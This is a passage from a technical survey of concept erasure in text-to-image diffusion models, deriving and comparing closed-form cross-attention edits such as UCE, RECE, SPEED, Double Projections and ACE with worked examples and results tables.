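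TILDE also has the lowest average FADE of the eleven methods in its comparison, at 130. Cho and colleagues' unedited models averaged about 93 on the same three painters. The two set-ups differ in detail, but the figures suggest that TILDE, too, ends farther from the retain-only reference than an unedited model does. The reference is itself imperfect, because in *TILDE* it is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the style collection without one painter, and Stable Diffusion had already learned Van Gogh from the web.

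## Preservation terms in closed-form weight edits

A closed-form edit can serve the same two goals as a fine-tuning loss, but finding the best compromise takes a single calculation. $W_K$ and $W_V$ simply multiply the text embeddings, so the squared error is quadratic in the new weights and its minimum has a formula.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the general form of these edits with only an erasure term, which matches the target's output to the anchor's. This term alone leaves the edited matrix almost entirely undetermined, because it constrains the matrix along only one direction in the 768-dimensional text embedding space of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

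TIME, a forerunner of UCE, penalises any change to the matrix, whichever direction it affects. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, object that this penalty protects no concept in particular, so an edit that makes the model draw more female doctors might also change how it draws teachers. UCE therefore adds a list of concepts to protect.

### Deriving the UCE solution

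Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a target, $a_i$ that of its anchor, $p_j$ that of a retained concept and $W_0$ the original matrix. UCE minimises

$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0a_i\|^2+\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2 .$$

The anchor for a painter might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0a_i)c_i^{\top}+\sum_j(Wp_j-W_0p_j)p_j^{\top}=0 .$$

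Moving the terms that contain $W$ to one side and solving gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The left factor pairs each embedding with the output it should have. If the listed embeddings all had length one and were orthogonal to each other, multiplying this factor by $c_i$ would give exactly $W_0a_i$. When embeddings overlap, the result also includes part of the other embeddings' outputs, and the inverse on the right corrects for this.

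The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span all 768 dimensions, which a short list cannot do. UCE's derivation solves this by adding one retained vector along each coordinate axis. These vectors add a multiple of the identity matrix, $\rho I$, which is a ridge penalty on the size of the change. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents this penalty as a third term in UCE's objective that helps with preservation and guarantees that the inverse exists.

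For a single target, the change $\Delta=W-W_0$ has a simpler form. With $b=W_0(a-c)$ as the intended change,

$$\Delta=b\,c^{\top}N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\rho I .$$

Any embedding $x$ therefore shifts by $b$ times $c^{\top}N^{-1}x$. If this factor is 1, the embedding moves as far as the target was meant to move, and if it is 0, the embedding does not move. The simplest edit, $bc^{\top}$, has the same form without $N^{-1}$. Since $N$ contains only text embeddings, a program can invert it once and reuse the result in every cross-attention layer.

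### A worked example

Take a target $c=(1,0)$, a retained concept $p=(0.8,0.6)$ and a ridge of 0.1. Both embeddings have length one, and their overlap is 0.8. Without a preservation term,

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c^{\top}N^{-1}=(0.909,\;0).$$

The target moves 0.909 of the intended distance, and $p$ moves $0.8\times0.909=0.727$. Adding $pp^{\top}$ gives

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}1.74&0.48\\0.48&0.46\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det N=1.74\times0.46-0.48^2=0.57,$$

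$$c^{\top}N^{-1}=\frac{(0.46,\;-0.48)}{0.57}=(0.807,\;-0.842).$$

Now the target moves 0.807, and $p$ moves $0.8\times0.807-0.6\times0.842=0.140$. The negative second component cancels most of the shift that $p$ would otherwise receive from its overlap with the target. The preservation term reduces the damage to $p$ by about four fifths and the target's intended change by about a tenth.

Implementations can also multiply the preservation term by a weight. The same calculation gives these shifts:

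| Ridge | Preservation weight | Shift of target | Shift of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.727 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.786 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 nearly eliminates the remaining damage to the retained concept and reduces the target's change by only another 0.02. The reduction is small because the two embeddings point in clearly different directions. If their overlap were 0.95, a very large weight would leave the target with only 0.49 of its intended change.

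The effect of the ridge depends on its size relative to the squared length of the embeddings. If both embeddings were ten times longer, a ridge of 0.1 would have the same effect as a ridge of 0.001 at their current length. At a preservation weight of 1, the target would then move 0.997 and $p$ would move 0.002.

### Can a penalty protect a concept fully?

Two papers argue that it can't. The argument by Zhang and colleagues concerns a single target and an $N$ without the ridge. Suppose that for some retained concept $p$ and some positive $\lambda$,

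$$c^{\top}N^{-1}p\;\ge\;\lambda\,c^{\top}N^{-1}c .$$

Then $\|\Delta p\|\ge\lambda\|\Delta c\|$, so the retained concept shifts at least $\lambda$ times as far as the target. This follows because both shifts are multiples of the same vector $b$, which makes the ratio of their lengths equal to the ratio of the two numbers in the assumption. The theorem is correct, but its assumption already implies damage to the retained concept. The theorem also does not establish when a positive $\lambda$ exists.

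If the target and retained embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no positive $\lambda$ exists. Some matrix then moves the target all the way to its anchor and leaves every retained embedding exactly where it was. Both parts of the objective are zero for that matrix, so least squares has no reason to compromise. In the example, removing the ridge gives $c^{\top}N^{-1}=(1,\,-1.333)$. The target moves 1, and $p$ moves $0.8-0.8=0$, despite an overlap of 0.8. (When the list is too short for $N$ to have an inverse, the pseudoinverse gives the same result.)

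This changes when the target is linearly dependent on the retained concepts. Suppose the retain set contains both $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$. The target is a weighted sum of the two, so no edit can move it and leave both unchanged. Without a ridge term, the target moves 0.439 and each retained concept moves 0.351. The theorem applies here, with $\lambda=0.8$.

Li and colleagues claim more broadly that, in the version with a ridge, the total squared shift of the retained concepts always stays above some positive constant. They assume that the weights on the three terms are nonzero, that $W_0$ has full rank, that the retained embeddings do not span the whole space and that the target and anchor differ. The claim fails in a simple case that meets all these assumptions. Let the target be $(1,0)$ and the only retained concept be $(0,1)$. Then $N=(1+\rho)I$, so $c^{\top}N^{-1}p=0$ and the retained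 concept does not move.

The proof wrongly bounds a product of matrices by the smallest nonzero singular value of one of them. That step ignores directions in which the edit has no effect, and here the retained concept lies in such a direction.

The claim does hold in a more limited form. For one target and one retained concept of length one, with overlap $s$ and equal weights on the two terms, the retained concept shifts by

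$$\frac{\rho s}{(1+\rho)^2-s^2},$$

which is zero only if the ridge or the overlap is zero. Related concepts usually overlap, so in practice a ridge does leave some damage. The formula also shows that this damage can be very small, so knowing that it is above zero says little about whether anyone would notice it in a picture.

### Which conditions hold in practice

Damage to a listed concept therefore has three possible sources: a ridge term, linear dependence, or real prompts whose embeddings differ from those on the list.

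UCE's derivation includes a ridge, and Li and colleagues describe adding one as standard practice. Vision Unlearning, a software library with a version of UCE adapted from the original code, has separate settings for the erasure weight, the preservation weight and the ridge. RamailoTech's *Train Config*, a settings file for another third-party version, sets these to 1, 0.1 and 0.1. With embeddings of length one, these values match the second row of the table above, where $p$ still moves by 0.513. The example commands in a copy of the code repository for *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* leave the ridge at whatever value the script contains, so they do not show whether the original script also uses 0.1.

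Embeddings become linearly dependent when the lists of concepts are long. Those example commands erase two painters and protect three, and five embeddings in 768 dimensions are very unlikely to be linearly dependent. But in one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased $n$ artists and protected the other $1{,}000-n$. A thousand embeddings in 768 dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so the edit has to compromise among its targets even without a ridge. By default, MACE takes its retained embeddings from MS-COCO captions, and that list is long enough to guarantee an inverse but also to make dependence likely.

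In every preservation list, the listed embeddings differ from those that users' prompts produce. The program encodes "Monet" on its own, whereas a user may type "a garden in the style of Monet". CLIP's encoder adds information about each token's position and about other tokens, so the embedding of "Monet" is different in the longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues say this is why even their own method, which forbids any change to the listed embeddings, does not preserve those concepts perfectly, and that UCE has the same problem.

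In the example, if the real embedding is $p+\delta$, the extra shift is $c^{\top}N^{-1}\delta$. Without a ridge, $c^{\top}N^{-1}$ has length 1.67, so a deviation of length 0.1 can add a shift of up to 0.17. With the ridge of 0.1 and equal weights, the length is 1.17 and the extra shift is at most 0.12. The ridge therefore harms the listed embedding slightly but makes the edit less sensitive to variations on it. Removing the ridge to protect the list exactly may do more damage to the prompts that people actually write.

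### How much the preservation term helps

The most direct comparison of edits with and without the preservation term comes from a related task. Gandikota and colleagues used closed-form edits to balance the proportions of men and women that the model draws for 35 professions. Editing one profession tends to disturb others. They measured how far the proportion for each profession remained from an even split, as a fraction of the desired share. The average was 0.67 for the unedited model and 0.44 after TIME. Adding the preservation term to TIME reduced it to 0.31, but not every profession improved. The figure for "teacher" fell from 0.34 to 0.07, while the figure for "librarian" rose from 0.26 to 0.35.

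The evidence from erasure itself is less direct. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without a retain set. Accuracy on the other nine averaged 79.8%, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2%, while the ESD-u variant reduced it to 63.2%. The objects include a church, a fish and a parachute, so they may be too dissimilar to reveal much damage. Zhang and colleagues erased the same ten objects with UCE and found an average loss of 6.7 points on the others. The loss was zero after they erased "English springer" (a dog breed) but 15.1 points after they erased "church". They used different anchors and stricter scoring, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

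The experiment with a thousand artists shows that the compromise worsens as the number of targets grows. Gandikota and colleagues tested the edited models on MS-COCO captions and computed FID against real photographs.

| Artists erased | Artists protected | LPIPS from original (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited model) | – | 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
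| 1 | 999 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.13 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Erasing one artist hardly changes the pictures, even though 999 retained embeddings make an exact solution almost impossible. So linear dependence does not by itself cause serious damage. With 100 artists erased, the pictures still match their captions and look about as good as before, but they differ clearly from the originals. With 500 erased, general quality collapses.

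Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. The explanation may also be geometric, since 500 targets change the matrix in 500 directions and leave little room to preserve other concepts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each additional target also removes a name from the retain set.

### The last-token problem

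A preservation term can only balance the erasure of the embeddings that the program edits. When a name has several tokens, UCE edits only the last one. To erase "golf ball", it changes the response to "ball" in that phrase and leaves "golf" unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who used "sphere" as the anchor, point out that the model then receives something like "golf sphere", and a golf sphere still looks like a golf ball. After their UCE edits, a classifier recognised a golf ball in 56% of pictures, down from 99%, and a cassette player in 12%, down from 78%.

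They then tried editing every token. They report in their appendix that this reduced the figure for golf ball from 12.0% to 2.0% and the loss on other objects from 20.8 to 16.2 points. But in their main results table, 12.0 and 20.8 are the figures for cassette player, while those for golf ball are 56.0 and 6.2. The 3.3-point loss they quote in the appendix for their own method also comes from the cassette player row. The test therefore probably concerned cassette players, so it is unclear how much editing every token would help with golf balls.

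The last-token rule is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Five other objects in the test have two-word names, including "French horn" and "garbage truck", and UCE reduced their accuracy to 6% or less. Zhang and colleagues argue that "golf" and "cassette" carry most of the meaning of their phrases, which would explain the difference. But Gandikota and colleagues describe the same last-token rule and report that erasure reduced accuracy to 0.8% for golf ball and 0% for cassette player.

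The choice of anchor may account for part of this gap, since a golf ball is already a sphere. The code may also have changed, because its repository lists support for newer models that the original paper did not test. Zhang and colleagues applied UCE to one of these models, FLUX, editing the embedding layer instead of cross-attention. It removed cassette players completely but left golf balls recognisable in 76% of pictures and churches in 63%. "Church" is a single word, so some of these failures must have another cause.

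### What RECE adds

RECE (2024), short for reliable and efficient concept erasure, addresses another way in which a target can survive the edit. UCE changes the output for one embedding, but a different embedding may now produce the old output. In the worked example, suppose that $W_0$ is the identity matrix and the anchor is $(0,1)$. After the edit with equal weights and a ridge of 0.1, the new matrix is

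$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.193&0.842\\0.807&0.158\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying it by $(-0.243,\,1.243)$ gives $(1,0)$, the target's original output. There may be no ordinary prompt with that embedding, but an attacker can search for a prompt whose embedding is close to it.

RECE finds such embeddings with a second least-squares problem. If $W_k$ are the edited key and value matrices and $W_{0,k}$ the originals, it looks for the embedding $c'$ that minimises

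$$\sum_k\|W_kc'-W_{0,k}c\|^2+\gamma\|c'\|^2,$$

which has the solution

$$c'=\Big(\sum_kW_k^{\top}W_k+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}\sum_kW_k^{\top}W_{0,k}\,c .$$

RECE then erases $c'$ with a UCE edit and repeats the process for several rounds. Each step has a closed-form solution, so the procedure still takes only seconds. RECE penalizes the length of $c'$ to limit the effect on unrelated concepts.

Retained concepts can still change despite that penalty. Each round adds another target embedding, which can overlap with retained concepts just as the first one did. The UCE edits inside the loop still balance preservation against erasure, so small shifts can build up from round to round.

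## Null-space constraints on weight edits

Raising the coefficient on a preservation term brings the damage to a listed concept closer to zero. A null-space constraint makes it exactly zero by allowing only weight changes that have no effect on the listed embeddings. The edit is the allowed change that best erases the target.

Place the retained embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_0$. A weight change $\Delta$ leaves all of them alone if

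$$\Delta C_0=0,$$

which means that every row of $\Delta$ is at right angles to every retained embedding. The row vectors with this property form the null space of $C_0$ (strictly, its left null space). Such a change also has no effect on any weighted sum of the retained embeddings, because matrix multiplication is linear. The constraint therefore protects the whole space that the list spans, including many points that correspond to no prompt.

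### From continual learning to image generators

Li and colleagues trace the idea to continual learning. Adam-NSCL (2021) trains a network on one task after another. Before each step on a new task, it projects the gradient onto the null space of a matrix that summarises the features from earlier tasks, so the network's responses to the old data should barely change. AlphaEdit (2024) applies the same projection to language models, where researchers edit weights to correct individual facts. It confines each correction to the null space of the knowledge the model should keep.

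Researchers applied the projection to image generators within months. *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combined it with the closed-form edits of UCE and RECE. Junfeng Fang is also the first author of AlphaEdit. SPEED (ICLR 2026) and Double Projections (CVPR 2026) each derive their own version.

### The worked example under a hard constraint

As before, the target embedding is $c=(1,0)$ and the retained concept's embedding is $p=(0.8,0.6)$. In two dimensions, the only direction perpendicular to $p$ is $u=(0.6,-0.8)$. Every permitted change therefore has the form $\Delta=z\,u^{\top}$ for some vector $z$, and it shifts the output for an embedding $x$ by $(u\cdot x)\,z$.

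For the retained concept, $u\cdot p=0$, so it cannot move. For the target, $u\cdot c=0.6$, so moving it by the full intended change $b$ requires $z=b/0.6$. This gives

$$\Delta=1.67\,b\,u^{\top}=b\,(1,\,-1.33).$$

The target moves all the way, but the weight change is 1.67 times as large as the simplest unconstrained edit, $bc^{\top}$.

UCE's least squares without a ridge gives this same matrix whenever the target is not a weighted sum of the retained concepts. In that case, both methods make the smallest change that fully moves the target without moving the retained concepts.

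The two methods give different results once there is a ridge. With the earlier ridge of 0.1, the best permitted change is $z=1.30\,b$, which moves the target 0.78 of the intended distance and does not move $p$. UCE with equal weights moved the target 0.807 and $p$ 0.140. Under a hard constraint, the ridge weakens the erasure but no longer harms the listed concept.

For a target of length one, the result depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the target and the protected space. The part of the target that an edit can use has length $\sin\theta$, so

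$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|bc^{\top}\|}=\frac{1}{\sin\theta}\ \text{ without a ridge},\qquad \text{share of target moved}=\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\sin^2\theta+\rho}\ \text{ with a ridge }\rho .$$

| Overlap with protected space | Angle | Relative size of weight change, no ridge | Share of target moved, ridge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1.67 | 0.78 |
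| 0.95 | 18° | 3.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 7.09 | 0.17 |

The angle between a target concept and the whole protected space can be much smaller than the angle between the target and any single protected concept. A target that overlaps moderately with each of fifty protected concepts may lie almost entirely within the space they span.

A large weight change matters because it also acts on unlisted embeddings. For example, an unlisted concept at $(0.6,-0.8)$ overlaps with the target by 0.6. The simplest edit would shift this concept by 0.6 times the intended change, but the constrained edit shifts it by 1.67 times the intended change, which is farther than the target itself moves. Protecting $p$ exactly therefore makes the damage to this concept almost three times as large.

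### How SPEED computes its edit

Li and colleagues start from the same inputs as UCE: a matrix $C_1$ of target embeddings, a matrix $C_*$ of their anchors and the retained embeddings $C_0$. The edit then takes five steps.

1. The program multiplies $C_0$ by its own transpose. The product $C_0C_0^{\top}$ has the same null space as $C_0$, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it always measures 768 by 768, however long the list is.
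2. It decomposes the product as $C_0C_0^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top}$. Each column of $U$ is a direction in embedding space, and the matching entry of $\Lambda$, its singular value, is the sum of the squared components of all retained embeddings along that direction.
3. It keeps the columns whose singular value is zero. No retained concept has any component along these directions. They form a matrix $\hat U$.
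4. It builds the projector $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which removes from any vector the part that lies in the protected space. In the example, $P=uu^{\top}$. Whatever $\Delta$ is, the projected change $\Delta P$ satisfies $\Delta P\,C_0=0$.
5. It solves for the change that erases best after projection:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2 .$$

The objective needs no preservation term, because the projector has already made that term zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

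$$\Delta P=W(C_*-C_1)C_1^{\top}P\,M,\qquad M=(C_1C_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}.$$

For a single target this reduces to $b\,c^{\top}P/(1+c^{\top}Pc)$, which is the constrained edit from the example with a ridge of 1 instead of 0.1. At an overlap of 0.8, a ridge of that size would let the target move only 0.26 of the way for embeddings of length one, but 0.97 of the way for embeddings ten times as long. SPEED thus depends on the text encoder producing embeddings much longer than one.

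Li and colleagues add a second constraint for two inputs that the model uses for every picture, because a shift in either would alter every picture. The first is the start token, which opens every prompt. CLIP's encoder lets each token use information only from earlier tokens, so the start token's embedding is the same for every prompt. The second is the empty prompt. At each denoising step, the program makes one noise prediction for the user's prompt and one for an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them to make the picture follow the text more closely.

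If $C_2$ holds these embeddings, the extra condition is $\Delta P\,C_2=0$. The method of Lagrange multipliers inserts one more factor into the solution:

$$\Delta P=W(C_*-C_1)C_1^{\top}P\,Q\,M,\qquad Q=I-MC_2\,(C_2^{\top}PMC_2)^{-1}C_2^{\top}P .$$

Multiplying this by $C_2$ gives zero because the two parts of $Q$ cancel. With an exact projector, adding the two inputs to the retain set would give the same protection. The separate condition is useful because it holds exactly even when $P$ is only approximate, as it often is in practice.

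### The rank problem

Exact protection uses up dimensions. The number of free directions is

$$\dim(\text{null space})=768-\mathrm{rank}(C_0C_0^{\top}),$$

and each retained concept that is not a weighted sum of the others raises the rank by one. A list of 100 celebrities leaves at least 668 free directions. A list of 768 independent concepts leaves none, and the only change that satisfies the constraint is then no change at all. SPEED's starting lists are longer than that: 1,352 fictional characters for erasing a character and 1,734 artists for erasing a style.

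The usual remedy, which Li and colleagues take from AlphaEdit, is to treat small singular values as zero. This frees some directions for the edit in which the retained concepts have only small components, but those concepts are no longer fully protected.

Adding a second retained concept, $q=(0.6,0.8)$, to the example leaves no exact null space, because $p$ and $q$ together span the whole plane. The singular values of $C_0C_0^{\top}$ are now 1.96 and 0.04. Treating 0.04 as zero lets the edit use the direction $(0.71,-0.71)$, so the target can again change by the full intended amount. But $p$ then shifts by 0.2 of that change, and $q$ shifts equally in the opposite direction.

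Zhang and colleagues give a general limit for this kind of truncation. If the program protects the $k$ strongest directions of the retained matrix and frees the rest, the shift of any listed concept $p_i$ satisfies

$$\|\Delta p_i\|\le\|\Delta\|\,\sigma_{k+1},$$

where $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value among the freed directions. In the example, the limit is 0.28 and the actual shift is 0.2. The limit depends on the size of the weight change as well as on the cut-off, so a target close to the protected space weakens it.

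SPEED's cut-off is 0.1 for erasing a few concepts and 0.0001 for erasing many celebrities. These values apply to $C_0C_0^{\top}$, whose singular values are the squares of those of $C_0$, so they correspond to about 0.32 and 0.01 for the limit above. The celebrity tests can use the stricter value because their retain set is small.

An ablation by Li and colleagues shows how much the approximation can harm preservation. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the FID between pictures before and after the edit for four other painters. The FID averaged 50.4 with AlphaEdit's plain objective and the full list of artists, compared with 44.5 for UCE in the same paper. The supposedly exact constraint therefore preserved the other painters less well than UCE's penalty, though it also erased Van Gogh more strongly (a CLIP score of 27.20 against 28.10, from 28.75 before the edit).

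Protecting the start token and the empty prompt lowered the FID only slightly, to 48.2. Most of the improvement came from revising the retain set. SPEED drops the concepts that the edit would hardly disturb and adds variations on the rest, which lowered the FID to 29.4. The quality of a null-space edit therefore depends heavily on which concepts take up the available dimensions.

### SPEED's results

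The largest test extends the ten-celebrity experiment described earlier to 50 and 100 targets, all erased in one edit with "person" as the anchor. Li and colleagues generated 500 images of the erased celebrities and 500 of 100 other celebrities, then ran a celebrity detector on both sets. They also generated images for 1,000 MS-COCO captions and computed FID against the unedited model's images. MACE, the strongest competitor, combines closed-form edits with small trained adapters.

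| Method | Retained accuracy, 10 erased | Retained accuracy, 50 erased | Retained accuracy, 100 erased | Erased accuracy, 100 erased | FID on captions, 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 0 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 77.9% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 235.3 | 2.5 hours |
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 185.5 | 2.1 seconds |
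| RECE | 67.4% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 177.6 | 11 seconds |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 50.4 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 5.9% | 45.0 | 5 seconds |

After a hundred concepts are erased, SPEED loses about four points of accuracy on the concepts meant to be preserved, while MACE loses more than nine and UCE nearly seventy. MACE erases the target concepts slightly more thoroughly. The hundred celebrities in the preservation test are also SPEED's retain set, so its accuracy measures how well it protects concepts specified in advance. SPEED also noticeably changed the images generated from ordinary captions, with an FID of 45.

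It is unclear why UCE collapsed. Two hundred names can easily be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, so the list need not have forced a compromise between erasing and preserving. UCE's FID of 185 on everyday captions also suggests damage far beyond the listed names. SPEED plausibly avoids this damage because it exactly protects the start token and the empty prompt, but the ablation of that component covers only the removal of Van Gogh. Li and colleagues also ran the competing methods with their default settings, which may not have been tuned for a hundred targets.

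The gap between SPEED and UCE widens as more concepts are erased. When only Snoopy is erased, the average FID for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty is 21.7 with SPEED and 25.4 with UCE. Erasing Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob as well raises the FID for Pikachu from 16.8 to 21.4 with SPEED and from 19.1 to 29.2 with UCE.

Li and colleagues' table contains two exceptions to their claim that SPEED has the lowest FID on every non-target concept. When Picasso is erased, Monet's FID is 19.9 with SPEED and 16.7 with UCE. When Monet is erased, Picasso's FID is 41.2 with SPEED and 38.7 with UCE. Thirty people recruited online also judged whether Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were gone from sampled pictures. They judged the character gone in 98.5% of pictures with SPEED and 98.8% with RECE, even though RECE has much lower CLIP scores.

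Some of SPEED's advantage comes from editing only the value matrices, a choice unrelated to null spaces. Closed-form methods usually edit both the key and value matrices, but SPEED leaves the keys unchanged on the grounds that they mainly control layout. In another ablation on Van Gogh, Li and colleagues tested a version of SPEED that edits both.

| Edited matrices | CLIP score for Van Gogh (lower is better) | Average FID for four other painters (lower is better) |
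|---|---|---|
| SPEED, keys only | 27.67 | 37.2 |
| SPEED, keys and values | 26.24 | 42.0 |
| SPEED, values only | 26.29 | 29.4 |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 |

When it edits both matrices, SPEED preserves the other painters only slightly better than UCE does, though it still erases Van Gogh more strongly. The comparison does not include a version of UCE that edits only the values, which would have been useful.

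In the nudity test, the retain set contains only the empty prompt, so there is almost nothing for the projector to preserve. The FID on captions is 37.8 with SPEED and 38.6 with UCE. Prompts from a standard collection of risky requests still produce nudity 20% of the time with SPEED and 24% with UCE.

### Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues split the edit into two projections, one that chooses the anchor and one that protects the retained concepts.

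The first projection replaces a hand-picked anchor with a blend. The user names several safe concepts, such as "tower" and "factory" for the target "church", and stacks their embeddings in a matrix $S$. The anchor is then the point closest to the target in the space that they span:

$$c^*=S(S^{\top}S)^{+}S^{\top}c,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when the safe concepts are linearly dependent. A closer anchor generally means a shorter intended change $b=W_0(c^*-c)$, and everything off the list then shifts less as well. This step is optional. With a single safe concept, the method simply uses that concept's embedding as the anchor, as UCE does.

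The second projection is the null-space constraint. Let the columns of $U_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the null space. Any permitted change has the form $ZU_2^{\top}$, and the target enters only through $x=U_2^{\top}c$, its components along the free directions. The smallest change that moves the target all the way is

$$\Delta W=\frac{b\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\,U_2^{\top}.$$

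In the example, $U_2$ is the single direction $u$ and $x=0.6$, which gives the matrix $b\,(1,-1.33)$ again. The formula has no ridge term, so nothing limits the size of the weight change when $x$ is small. If the target lies entirely in the protected space, $x$ is zero and the formula is undefined. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the strongest directions, as described above.

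They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ten objects from their UCE test and five painters, erasing one at a time. They counted an object as present only when ResNet-50, an image classifier, ranked it first, and they treated near-synonymous labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player", as one. For painters, they used CLIP to match each picture to a list of styles and descriptions. ConceptPrune, one of the comparison methods, removes individual neurons.

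| Method | Erased object still recognised | Average loss on other objects | Erased style still recognised | Average loss on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.9% | – | 79.5% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points | 21.0% | 8.8 points |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points | 19.2% | 16.7 points |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points | 17.2% | 6.7 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 14.5% | 1.1 points |
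| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 11.7% | 0.5 points |

Double Projections does less damage than UCE for all ten objects and takes about as long (7.4 seconds against 7.2). But two targets, "cassette player" and "church", account for more than half of UCE's average loss. Over the other eight, the average losses are 3.9 points for UCE and 1.8 for Double Projections. For styles, both losses are so small that the difference of 0.6 points may not be meaningful.

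It is also unclear how much of the difference the null space explains. Both methods used the same single anchor for each object, so the first projection did not contribute. If the retain set consists of the other nine objects, their embeddings leave about 759 free directions, and, given the same embeddings, UCE without a ridge would produce the same matrix as Double Projections. In that case, the gap must come from UCE's ridge or from other details of the code, such as editing only the last token of a name.

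In the same test on FLUX, where Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layer, UCE left the target recognisable in 23.9% of pictures and Double Projections in 1.0%. The average loss on other objects differed less, at 2.2 points for UCE and 0.6 for Double Projections. (The paper's discussion gives 23.9% as UCE's loss, but the results table lists that figure as its erased accuracy.) In a separate test with "church" as the target, adding "tower" to "factory" as a second safe concept lowered recognition of churches from 12% to 3% and the loss on other objects from 0.3 to 0.1 points. This test covered only one target, but it suggests that a blended anchor can improve both erasure and preservation.

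### ACE and the cross projection

ACE begins with the same two operations, an erasing edit and a projection onto the null space of normal text. Wang and colleagues add a third because the attention layer recombines keys and values, which could mix traces of an unsafe concept with the rest of the prompt.

In the third step, ACE projects the anchor's key onto the null space of the values that normal prompts produce, and uses the result, rather than the anchor's key itself, as the goal for the target's key. For the value matrix, it projects the anchor's value onto the null space of the normal keys. It isn't obvious why this should help, because attention compares keys with queries from the picture and never takes a dot product between a key and a value.

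Wang and colleagues compared UCE and ACE after erasing 1,000 concepts. On MS-COCO captions, the CLIP score was 31.4 for the unedited model, 22.1 after UCE and 29.2 after ACE. FID against real photographs was 14.4 for the unedited model, 69.2 after UCE and 47.4 after ACE. Both methods reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 14% to 2%. Wang and colleagues describe ACE's pictures after 1,000 erasures as indistinguishable from the original model's, but an FID more than three times the original's does not support that. The results are for ACE as a whole, so they do not show whether the cross projection adds anything to the ordinary one.

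### Why listed concepts still change

If every token in a prompt had an embedding inside the protected space, the edited model would generate the same image as the original model from the same seed. But, as with UCE, the token embeddings in a user's prompt rarely match the listed ones, because in CLIP each token's embedding also depends on its position and the words before it.

Zhang and colleagues write out the effect of position. If $c_j$ is a token's content and $q_j$ its position vector, the constraint makes $\Delta W c_j$ zero, which leaves

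$$\Delta W(c_j+q_j)=\Delta W q_j .$$

The sum is a simplification because the encoder's attention layers also mix information between positions. Some information about a name therefore reaches the tokens after it, which a retain set containing only the name's own embedding does not cover.

These deviations matter most when the target is close to the protected space of retained concepts. For a target of length one, a deviation of length $\|\delta\|$ can shift the output by up to $\|\delta\|/\sin\theta$ times the intended change. At an overlap of 0.95, a deviation of 0.1 can shift it by 0.32 times the intended change, almost twice the 0.17 in the worked example. A ridge reduces this sensitivity to prompt wording, but under a hard constraint it does so by weakening the erasure.

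As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues edited the weights on FLUX before position and context enter. Pictures of non-target objects still changed, with an average LPIPS of 0.058 between the original and edited versions, compared with 0.118 for UCE. Presumably the edit shifted words in the prompts that were not on the list. Li and colleagues mention a broader limitation, that a linear projection may not capture how concepts interact inside a large non-linear network. They expect preservation to be weakest for concepts that are closely entangled or differ only subtly in style.

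### Edits that arrive one after another

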